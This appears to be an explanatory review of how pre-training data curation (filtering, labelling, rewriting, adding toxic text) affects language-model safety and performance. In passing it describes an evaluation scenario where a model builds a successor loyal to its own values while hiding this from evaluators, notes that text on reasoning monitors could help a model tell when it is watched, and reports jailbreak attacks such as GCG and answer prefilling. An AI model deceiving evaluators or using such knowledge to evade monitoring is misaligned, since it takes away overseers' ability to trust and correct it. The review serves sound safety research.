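# Which ways of curating pre-training data reduce unwanted model behaviour without losing performance

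## What it means to change a model through its pre-training data

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. Its developers feed it a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The model can learn whatever the documents contain, including grammar, organic chemistry, insults and the plots of films about computers that kill people. Data curation is any deliberate change to this collection before training. Much of it is meant only to improve quality, but some is meant to make the finished model safer. Researchers still disagree about when that works and how much useful ability the model loses.

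### From raw text to assistant

Language models are trained in stages of very different sizes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) describes a typical sequence for models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Pre-training used 500 billion tokens of general web text. Mid-training added 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, plus some multiple-choice practice. This produced a base model, which continues text but hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Post-training then taught it that role by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text used in the earlier stages.

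Most safety training happens in post-training, and there is a fair amount of evidence that its effects are shallow. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that these effects often reach only the first few tokens of a response, and that further training on harmless data can erode them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, repeats a common description of safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes suppressing a capability from removing it. The main attraction of working on the pre-training data is that a capability the model never learned does not need to be suppressed.

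A similar argument applies to tendencies. Tice and colleagues cite work on "alignment elasticity", the finding that models resist further training and drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training. They use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it as, say, an AI assistant. Post-training starts from that mix. However, their own post-training was simple and left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which the leading developers now use routinely. Nobody knows how much of the prior remains after such training.

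The order of data within pre-training also seems to matter. Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using the same sources and the same safety-motivated changes to harmful text, and varied only when they introduced the changed text. Before that point, the models saw only safe documents. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those that first saw the changed text after 20% or 60% of training, and the least safe was the one that saw only safe documents throughout. Because a later start also means less changed text, this design can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

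### Five ways to treat a harmful sentence

Suppose a web forum contains the sentence "People from Eastmarch are all thieves, so never rent to them." (Eastmarch is an invented town.) A developer who finds it has five options.

| Operation | What ends up in the training text |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing. The sentence goes, usually along with the whole document around it. |
| Reweight | The same sentence, but once instead of fifty times. |
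| Label | The same sentence, with a marker for unsafe text inserted in it. |
| Rewrite | "Some landlords turned away tenants from Eastmarch and called them thieves. The charge was false and the practice illegal." |
| Add | The original sentence, and elsewhere a new document in which an AI assistant declines to write an advert that bars people from Eastmarch. |

Deleting text is usually called filtering. It nearly always involves some reweighting too, because the developer has to replace the deleted text. Tice and colleagues had 453.5 billion tokens left after filtering their web text, and they repeated some of the remaining documents to get back to 500 billion. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology relevant to weapons and filled gaps in their mid-training data with documents that a classifier had cleared despite their suspicious keywords, which kept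 the share of science in the mix roughly level. These two ways of filling the gap produce different models, although both count as "filtering".

In the version of labelling that Sam and colleagues used, a marker appears at random points inside harmful documents, and the model learns to predict it like any other token. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure can compare several possible continuations and drop those where the marker is a likely next token. The harmful text stays in the training data and helps steer the model away from producing more of it. For rewriting, the team used a second, small language model, which kept the factual content and added an explanation of why the behaviour was harmful.

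### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model knows or can do. A propensity is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise.

O'Brien and colleagues measured a capability, using a public multiple-choice benchmark as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. One question asks which viral vector (a virus that carries genes into cells) works well in both dividing and non-dividing cells, and a model that doesn't know has to guess. Tice and colleagues measured a propensity. In one of their questions, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, while hiding this from evaluators, to the model's own values. The question gives both options, so choosing the bad one takes no expertise.

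A filter could work on the vector question because the fact appears in a limited number of documents, mostly scientific papers, and a model trained without them would have trouble reconstructing it. Disloyalty, rudeness and a willingness to help burglars don't depend on such a limited set of documents. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words and ordinary knowledge of what hurts people, and it will still encounter plenty of treachery in novels and court reports after a filter has removed the worst forums. A model that has seen no harmful text may also be worse at recognising a harmful request. From these considerations, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesised that filtering can build durable safeguards against knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, but not against propensities, which need no precise knowledge.

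*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives a small demonstration of the difficulty in an artificial medical setting. After the explicitly unsafe text was deleted, attackers could still get harmful answers from the model 30.6% of the time by writing the opening words of the answer themselves, and 43.2% of the time after further training on harmless data. The model was generalising unsafe behaviour from the safe text that remained. A stricter filter, which removed all unsafe outcomes, brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Web text is far larger and more repetitive than this artificial data, so filtering it may not reduce accuracy by the same amount.

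The two categories also overlap. Tice and colleagues give the example of documents that explain how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. These documents contain technical knowledge, but they could also help a model infer when someone is watching, and so affect how it behaves.

### Measuring the benefit and the cost

To judge the effect of changing the pre-training data, a researcher needs a score for the unwanted behaviour, scores for the model's other abilities, and a second model to compare against.

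The behaviour score might be the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned option, or the share of attacks that get a harmful answer. These scores can be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology benchmark, where blind guessing would get 25%, so a model could score well above chance without knowing anything about viruses. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

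Researchers mostly measure lost performance with standard benchmarks such as MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The drop in these scores is called the safety tax, although Tice and colleagues also include the difficulty of implementing a method, since developers skip methods that are awkward to use. An experiment tries to keep out knowledge in the forget domain and preserve knowledge in the retain domain. Performance is most likely to drop on subjects close to the forget domain, so O'Brien and colleagues scored school and college biology separately from the 53 MMLU subjects that have little to do with biology.

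Losses in performance are hard to detect in small models. The models of Sam and colleagues averaged between 35.6% and 37.2% over seven benchmarks regardless of timing, but they scored only between 4.9% and 7.4% on GSM8K, so they had hardly any mathematical ability to lose.

The comparison model has to match the curated model in everything except the curation, including the number of training tokens. A model trained on less text is worse at most things, including the unwanted ones, and an experimenter could mistake that for an effect of the filter. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens, 550 billion. Commercial and scientific models are often released without such a comparison model. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. As *The Effectiveness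 and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how the model would have performed without that filter.

### Why an accurate filter deletes mostly harmless text

Precision and recall measure how well a filter sorts documents. Precision is the share of deleted documents that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter deleted. Raising one tends to lower the other, and this trade-off is much worse because harmful text is rare.

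If 1,000 of a million documents are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest is right about 98% of all documents. But it deletes 19,980 harmless documents (2% of 999,000) along with 950 harmful ones, so its precision, the share of deleted documents that are harmful, is below 5%. If the developer makes the classifier more cautious, so that it flags 0.1% of harmless documents and catches, say, 70% of harmful ones, it deletes 999 harmless documents and 700 harmful ones, and leaves 300 harmful documents in the training data.

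The simplest filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. In tests, its recall was 98%, and its precision was 58% on one set of documents and 44% on another. More than a third of the documents in the second set were on the target topic, a far higher share than on the web. The filter removed 8.42% of documents from the actual pre-training data. When a classifier reviewed those documents and deleted only the ones it scored above 0.5, the share removed fell to 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right, almost nine in ten of the documents that the simple filter removed had little to do with the target topic.

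Removing some harmless text need not hurt performance much. Using the list alone throughout training lowered the average over four general benchmarks from 56.05% to 55.53%. The web is repetitive, so a model can often learn the same harmless facts from other text.

Missing documents that should be removed may be a more serious error than removing documents that should be kept. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that filtering needs near-perfect recall, since the documents it misses can be enough to teach the capability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested the effect of label noise by randomly corrupting a good classifier's judgements. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can still set it for high recall at low precision, but that does more damage to the retain domain. The experiments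 suggest that large enough models can make up the loss from the text that remains, so this approach may be workable for developers with a great deal of computing power.

### What the 2026 reviews say

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, says that filtering "seems to be more effective" against harmful capabilities in broad knowledge domains than against narrower behaviours. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can build durable safeguards, but filtering to prevent simple propensities such as toxicity, or to remove niche scientific topics, does not.

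This hypothesis is slightly muddled because it mixes the distinction between knowledge and propensity with the distinction between broad and narrow targets. A niche scientific topic is knowledge, so if knowledge were easy to filter because it appears in few documents, niche topics should be the easiest to filter. But perhaps a model can infer a narrow topic from the related science that the filter leaves in place, in which case the breadth of the target matters more than whether it is knowledge or a propensity.

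Some results don't fit the view that filtering limits technical knowledge better than it changes propensities. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering did little for gpt-oss, an openly released OpenAI model, even though the target was technical knowledge. When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI systems, their base model chose the misaligned option on 31% of questions instead of 45%, which is a clear change in a propensity. The reviews are also not independent of the experiments. O'Brien and Casper led *Deep Ignorance* and co-wrote *Open Technical Problems*, and Casper belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from separate teams would be.

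### Why the evidence comes in slowly

A researcher can try out a new post-training method on an existing model, but testing a pre-training filter properly means training a model from scratch, and another for comparison. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip for AI data centres, or more than two years on a single chip. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering itself took less than 1% of the computation used for training. But as Casper and colleagues note, researchers may only discover that a filter is bad at the end of a long run, and may then have to start again.

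So most experiments are run only once. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat theirs with different random starting points, although they cite work suggesting that such repeats usually give similar results. With a single run, it is hard to tell whether a small difference comes from the change in data or from chance. One filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* beat the unfiltered one by seven percentage points on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing virology probably didn't cause that gain, and chance or the replacement text is a more likely explanation. A two-point loss attributed to a safety intervention deserves the same suspicion.

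The other gap is model size. Most of these models have between one and seven billion parameters, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. The companies that train larger models could find out, but they publish little. O'Brien and colleagues found no precise account, in what leading developers had disclosed by 2025, of what anyone had filtered, how much, or with what effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's description of a new language model from November, lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and defers filters tailored to individual harms to future work.

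## Removing low-quality and toxic web text

Developers delete far more text for being badly written than for being harmful. They usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of spam, menus, garbled translation and repetitive pages. Quality filters remove this material to make models more capable, while toxicity filters remove insults, slurs and sexual content to make models better behaved. Both use word lists or classifiers. Developers often run both on the same text, although quality filtering can partly undo the effect of toxicity filtering.

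### How a quality filter chooses text

The usual quality filter is a classifier. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) examined why the standard method works. To train the classifier, the developer collects a small set of documents that seem good, such as Wikipedia articles or well-answered questions, and an equally large random sample of web pages. A program converts each document into a list of numbers that summarises its content, and a simple classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then scores every web page by how likely it is to belong to the good set, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, for example the top 10%, and deletes the rest.

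The recipe raises test scores. The team trained models of 350 million parameters on text filtered with different good sets and varying strictness, keeping enough text that no run had to repeat any. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was a good set of mathematical web pages, where a very strict filter selected such specialised text that accuracy dipped.

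For most of the good sets, as the filter became stricter, the model got better at predicting the good set's text up to a point and then got worse. With two of them, strict filtering produced a model that predicted the good set less well than one trained on the unfiltered web. This is evidence against the common explanation that the filter finds web pages that resemble the good set, because training on such pages should make a model better at predicting that set.

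The reason is what the score measures. If *G* is how common a type of document is in the good set, and *W* is how common it is on the web, an ideal classifier gives it a score of

*G* / (*G* + *W*).

Suppose news articles make up 10% of both the good set and the web, while worked exam answers make up 1% of the good set and 0.01% of the web. News articles score 0.5 and exam answers score 0.99, so the filter ranks exam answers higher even though news articles are ten times as common in the good set. A document's score depends as much on how rare that kind of document is on the web as on how common it is in the good set.

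Training on text selected by a quality filter can work better than training directly on the good text used to build the filter. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this in work first published as *The Data-Quality Illusion*. They built a large "good" set from the top 20% of web text and trained one model on it, which reached 50.1% accuracy. They then built a new filter that used this set as its model of good writing, and trained a second model on the top 1% of web text it chose. That model reached 53.8%. They conclude that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, and that "quality" in this sense means little more than suitability for the usual tests.

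### Whether filtering still helps when computing power is plentiful

A developer with only enough computing power to train on a fraction of the web should choose the best fraction. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filtering when the limit is text rather than computing power. They took random samples of unfiltered Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of the smallest sample, which had about 670 million tokens. The loosest filter kept only pages with at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "with", which left 50.4% of the text. RefinedWeb, a set of simple rules, left 13%. DCLM-Baseline, which adds a quality classifier and removes duplicates, left 2.1%.

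They then trained models of different sizes on each version for increasing lengths of time, repeating the text when necessary, and recorded the best result for each version. Their main measure was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with those trained on text from four of the five filters. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered text did better than those trained on any of the filtered versions after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The test text came from three filtered or machine-written collections, so the result isn't simply due to models learning to predict low-quality text.

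The team also deliberately added junk, some of it strings of random letters and some of it extra web pages with their words in random order. The random strings barely reduced large models' performance, and the shuffled pages even improved it, presumably because "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a shuffled page about France. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages eventually beat the plain sample, except the one with eight times as much shuffled text as real text, which was still improving when training stopped.

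Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can keep bad text apart from good, while a small one has to use the same parameters for both. They prove a version of this for a very simple linear model. They don't expect it to hold for text that is wrong in a convincing way, such as pages that give Copenhagen as the capital of France, and they offer a formula for when a filter helps with that. Let *p* be the share of relevant training text that supports the right answer to a question. Let *r* be the fraction of the wrong text that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of the right text that it keeps. The improvement from filtering is then

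−log(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*).

A filter that keeps wrong text half as often as right text has *r* = 0.5. Its gain is 0.29 if half of the relevant text is right before filtering (*p* = 0.5), but only 0.05 if 90% is right. A harsh filter that deletes most of the right text along with the wrong can raise *r* above 1, in which case filtering does damage. A small check of Common Crawl pages on four MMLU subjects suggested that *p* is usually high, with at least ten times as many pages supporting the correct answer as contradicting it.

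Developers still have reason to filter now, because the more text there is, the more training unfiltered text needs to overtake filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten over one of 10 billion. For a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, the team estimates that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs today, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since the full collection is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample they trained on.

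The two studies mostly agree. Nait Saada and colleagues used small models that saw each document once, a setting in which Mohri and colleagues also find that filters help. However, Mohri and colleagues rely mainly on loss, and Nait Saada and colleagues showed that loss on good text and scores on tests can move in opposite directions. The results of Mohri and colleagues on three easy benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern as the loss, with much more noise.

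Neither team measured behaviour, and low loss is no evidence of good behaviour, because a model that predicts insults accurately also has low loss. Their results do imply that deleting text doesn't harm performance, and may even improve it, while computing power is scarce, but that once computing power is plentiful, every deletion removes something a large model could have used. A narrow safety filter need not reduce performance much, because it can remove very little. The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 1% of documents, while RefinedWeb removes 87% of the text.

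### The word list behind C4

One reason to remove toxic text before training is that its effects are hard to remove afterwards. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced a widely used set of prompts for provoking toxic text, tested models after further training on other documents. Without prompts, the models produced toxic text less often, but prompts could still lead them to produce it.

An early and influential filter was a list of forbidden words. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Google researchers cleaned with simple rules. One rule deleted every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list came from a search engine, which had used it to stop autocomplete from suggesting embarrassing words. That is much easier than judging whole documents, because users lose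 very little if autocomplete never suggests the word "sex".

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without this rule and examined what the rule had deleted. The rule cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, removing fewer than 8% of the pages but more than a fifth of the text. The deleted pages were on average about three times as long as those that stayed, as one would expect when a single listed word is enough to delete a page, because longer pages are more likely to contain one.

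In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Words for sexual orientations were more likely to appear in deleted pages than words for racial and ethnic groups. The team read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

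The list also removed some dialects of English more than others. Dodge and colleagues sorted the pages with a statistical model of dialects and found that the list had deleted 42% of those in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English (the term used by the model's makers) and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so its classifications of web pages are rough, but a sevenfold difference is hard to attribute to that. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the pages in C4. The team recommended against using word lists to filter web text at all.

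A classifier can take context into account, but it also makes mistakes. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity and was trained on people's ratings of online comments. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) lists harmless sentences about gay people that Perspective scored as highly toxic. A cheerful anniversary greeting to a gay family scored 0.89 out of 1, and a description of an unnamed capital as an attractive place for a gay and lesbian weekend break scored 0.80. A model wrote these sentences after its developers had tried to make it less toxic. Such errors therefore also affect measurement, because a researcher who uses Perspective to score a model's output will count some friendly sentences as toxic.

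Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that attempts to make models less toxic made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities. The methods they tested work on an existing model, though later work sometimes cites the result as a finding about filters. But they traced the damage to misleading patterns in the datasets used to train toxicity classifiers, and a pre-training filter trained on similar data could easily pick up the same patterns.

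### Less toxic, and worse at recognising toxicity

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each to test how the age, sources, quality and toxicity of the training text affect a model. For the toxicity experiments, they took a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list and deleted documents that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective.

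Stricter filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it, even after the team had fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of the recognition tasks. The models that recognised toxic text best were trained on data from an "inverse" filter, which deleted the *least* toxic 8%. A company that wants a model for moderating comments should therefore keep, or even increase, the share of toxic text in its pre-training data.

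There was also a cost in general ability, which the team measured on a large collection of question-answering tests:

| Filter | Text kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Remove toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Remove toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Remove toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Remove the least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |
| Remove the lowest-quality text | 91% | +2.5% |

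Longpre and colleagues note that the losses from toxicity filtering may come simply from having less text, but this can't be the full explanation, because the last two filters also removed text and the scores went up. The experiment doesn't include a model trained after removing the same amount of text at random, so we can't tell how much of the 2.7% is due to losing toxic text in particular. At the mildest threshold, filtering did not lower the scores.

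Quality filters made models better at answering questions and recognising toxic text, but also more likely to produce toxic text themselves. One likely reason is that toxic text is often well written. Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source the team examined, and they also scored high for quality. When the team left books out of a different collection, the models produced less toxic text but did worse on question answering. However, a filter that removed the highest-quality text also increased toxic output, which the quality of books can't explain.

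### What developers filter now, and whom it affects

Most current developers don't say how they filter for harm. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) read 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets. They found eight approaches, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, website blacklists, human review and unexplained references to an internal "safety policy". For ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of any approach. They also found that newer reports tend to describe filters in less detail than those from around 2020 to 2023.

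They then ran seven filters on English pages from the Common Crawl of August 2024. They looked for sentences or documents that named a person listed in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many of these mentions each filter would delete. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
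|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, modelled on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

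Stranisci and Hardmeier stress that every word list and toxicity classifier removes mentions of women most often. Their figures support this, but the gap varies a lot. It is 0.02 percentage points for Perspective and substantial for the C4 word list. Part of the C4 gap comes from removing the kind of text the list was meant to remove, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor. The quality filters remove many times more text than all the others, and they remove mentions of men more often than mentions of women.

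The filters also differ in what they flag as toxic. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the Dolma classifier 2,649, and profanity-check flagged only about a third of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. It is therefore very important to know which toxicity filter a developer used on a model's training text.

The study also tested whether a quality filter works as a safety filter. The filter modelled on pages popular on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged, which raised the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text by about a quarter. The filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the flagged ones (93.5% in the text, 90.5% in a table). Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models, but their results fit well with Longpre and colleagues' finding that quality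 filtering makes models more toxic.

In June 2026, the same two researchers and other colleagues followed this up with *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), which examined four pre-training filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen the inputs and outputs of a finished system. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. These percentages show which filter catches which sentences, but give little indication of how much of all writing about transgender people the filters remove.

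The pattern also differs between filters. Hatebase flagged 3.5% of transgender mentions and 5.7% of cisgender ones, because its list of slurs doesn't include the relevant vocabulary. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% of them and HateBERT, another classifier, flagged 0.4%. The case against the C4 word list is much stronger than the case against the other pre-training filters.

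Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, including one about how doctors examine a wart. This figure can't be taken as the filters' general error rate, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, and two students are a small panel, though they agreed with each other 85% of the time. The result fits what one would expect when harmful text is rare.

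### Adding toxic text on purpose

If seeing little toxic text makes a model bad at recognising it, the model may also be harder to train not to produce it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice, with different random starting points.

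Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a model stores concepts. Researchers think a model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activity. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. A developer who pushes the model away from one concept also pushes it away from whatever overlaps with it. Li and colleagues define the "entanglement" of a concept as the largest overlap between its direction and any other, from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for directions along the same line.

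They first studied this in a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into 4 dimensions. With *N* patterns and *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*)),

which is 0.43 here. In practice, most patterns had an entanglement of about 0.8. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than that, and became less so as the team added examples of them. By analogy, a model trained on very clean text may store toxicity in a direction that it shares with harmless concepts.

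In the real models, the team trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toic from harmless text using the activity of single attention heads, the small units in which a model combines information from different words. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none, but the 4chan model had more heads with very high probe accuracy, which are the heads that matter for the next step.

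That step was steering, in which a program shifts the activity of the 30 most informative heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. Li and two co-authors had earlier helped develop this technique. The team also tried a prompt that asked for respectful text, ordinary fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The team used Perspective to score the results from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen and *RealToxicityPrompts*.

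| Treatment | 4chan share | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 0% | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 10% | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
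| Medium steering | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After any of these treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Steering worked best when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's. The same pattern was very weak with ordinary fine-tuning, where the ToxiGen score fell from 39.3 to 37.6.

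The fairest comparison is between models with similar loss, used here as the measure of general ability. At a loss of about 2.86, the 4chan model with medium steering scores 8.2 on ToxiGen, and the clean model with strong steering scores 19.8. On RealToxicityPrompts the two are about equal, at 14.3 and 13.3, so the 4chan model's advantage under steering depends on the test. The DPO result is more convincing, because toxicity fell a lot on both tests and the loss hardly changed.

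Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an automatic method that searches for strings of text that make a model answer harmful requests. With steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts that could be chance. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time against both.

Before treatment, general ability hardly changed, with every version averaging 51% or 52% over eight benchmarks. At the same number of training tokens, MMLU scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so these models had little of the knowledge it tests, and it could easily miss a loss of ability that would show up in a better model.

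The work doesn't settle whether developers should filter toxic text, although the team describes it as a definitive answer. One reason is that the team compared C4, which is unusually clean, with a mix that is 10% 4chan and far more toxic than ordinary web text. In the less strictly cleaned version of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used, only 2% of the text scored above 0.95 on Perspective. Nobody has tested whether leaving that 2% in place has the same benefit as adding a lot of 4chan text.

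The experiment also doesn't show what would happen in larger models. The proposed mechanism depends on the model having too few dimensions to keep its concepts separate and too few examples of toxic text, and both limits may ease with scale. A larger model has more dimensions, so its concepts need not overlap as much, unless it also learns correspondingly more of them. Trillions of tokens of training data will also contain many insults, even if they make up a tiny share of the text. The model might therefore form a clear concept of toxicity without the added 4chan posts, which would then have only drawbacks. But the benefit could also persist or grow, since the DPO result came from a standard method that developers use on models of all sizes. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right share of toxic text by experiment.

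The finding has some support from elsewhere. In the timing experiment of Sam and colleagues, the base model that had seen only safe documents was the least safe, and extra documents about misaligned AI also appeared to help in one later experiment. But developers who release their models openly face a practical problem, because anyone with a copy can switch off the steering and would then have a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text. Rewriting toxic passages to explain what is wrong with them might teach a model what toxicity is with less of that risk.

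## Labelling or rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Deleting toxic text makes a model less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity, and most of the text that a filter deletes is harmless. Some researchers have therefore kept the harmful text, or an edited version, and added a signal about what is wrong with it. The signal ranges from a single token to a rewritten page. Training is otherwise unchanged, because the model still predicts the next token.

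### Conditional training

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared labelling with deletion on very small models, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text. Conditional training worked best. In this method, a program splits each document into segments (sentences in prose, lines in code) and scores each one. It puts a marker for good text before segments that score at or above a chosen threshold, and a marker for bad text before the rest. The model then trains on all the marked text. To generate text, the developer starts the prompt with the good marker.

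On a page from the forum in the earlier example, the good marker might come before "The flat has two bedrooms" and the bad marker before "People from Eastmarch are all thieves, so never rent to them." The model learns to produce both sentences, but it also learns that sentences like the second follow the bad marker.

If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the segments of a document, ordinary pre-training adjusts the model to increase

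log *P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ),

the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the document. With *c*₁ to *c*ₙ as the markers, conditional training increases

log *P*(*c*₁, *x*₁, *c*₂, *x*₂, …, *c*ₙ, *x*ₙ).

Because the model has to predict the markers too, it learns to predict whether the next segment will be bad. Later methods use this ability.

The team compared conditional training with four alternatives. Filtering deleted the documents with the lowest average scores and repeated the rest to reach the same number of tokens. Unlikelihood training kept the bad segments but taught the model to avoid them by increasing log(1 − *P*) for each of their tokens, where *P* is the probability the model gives the token. Reward-weighted regression weighted each segment by exp(*R*/β), where *R* is the segment's score and β sets how much the score matters. Advantage-weighted regression replaced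 *R* with the difference between the score and the score the model predicted.

Software rated the training text, not people, despite the paper's title. Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments, scored toxicity. A second program counted personal data such as email addresses, and a third counted breaches of the usual style rules for Python code.

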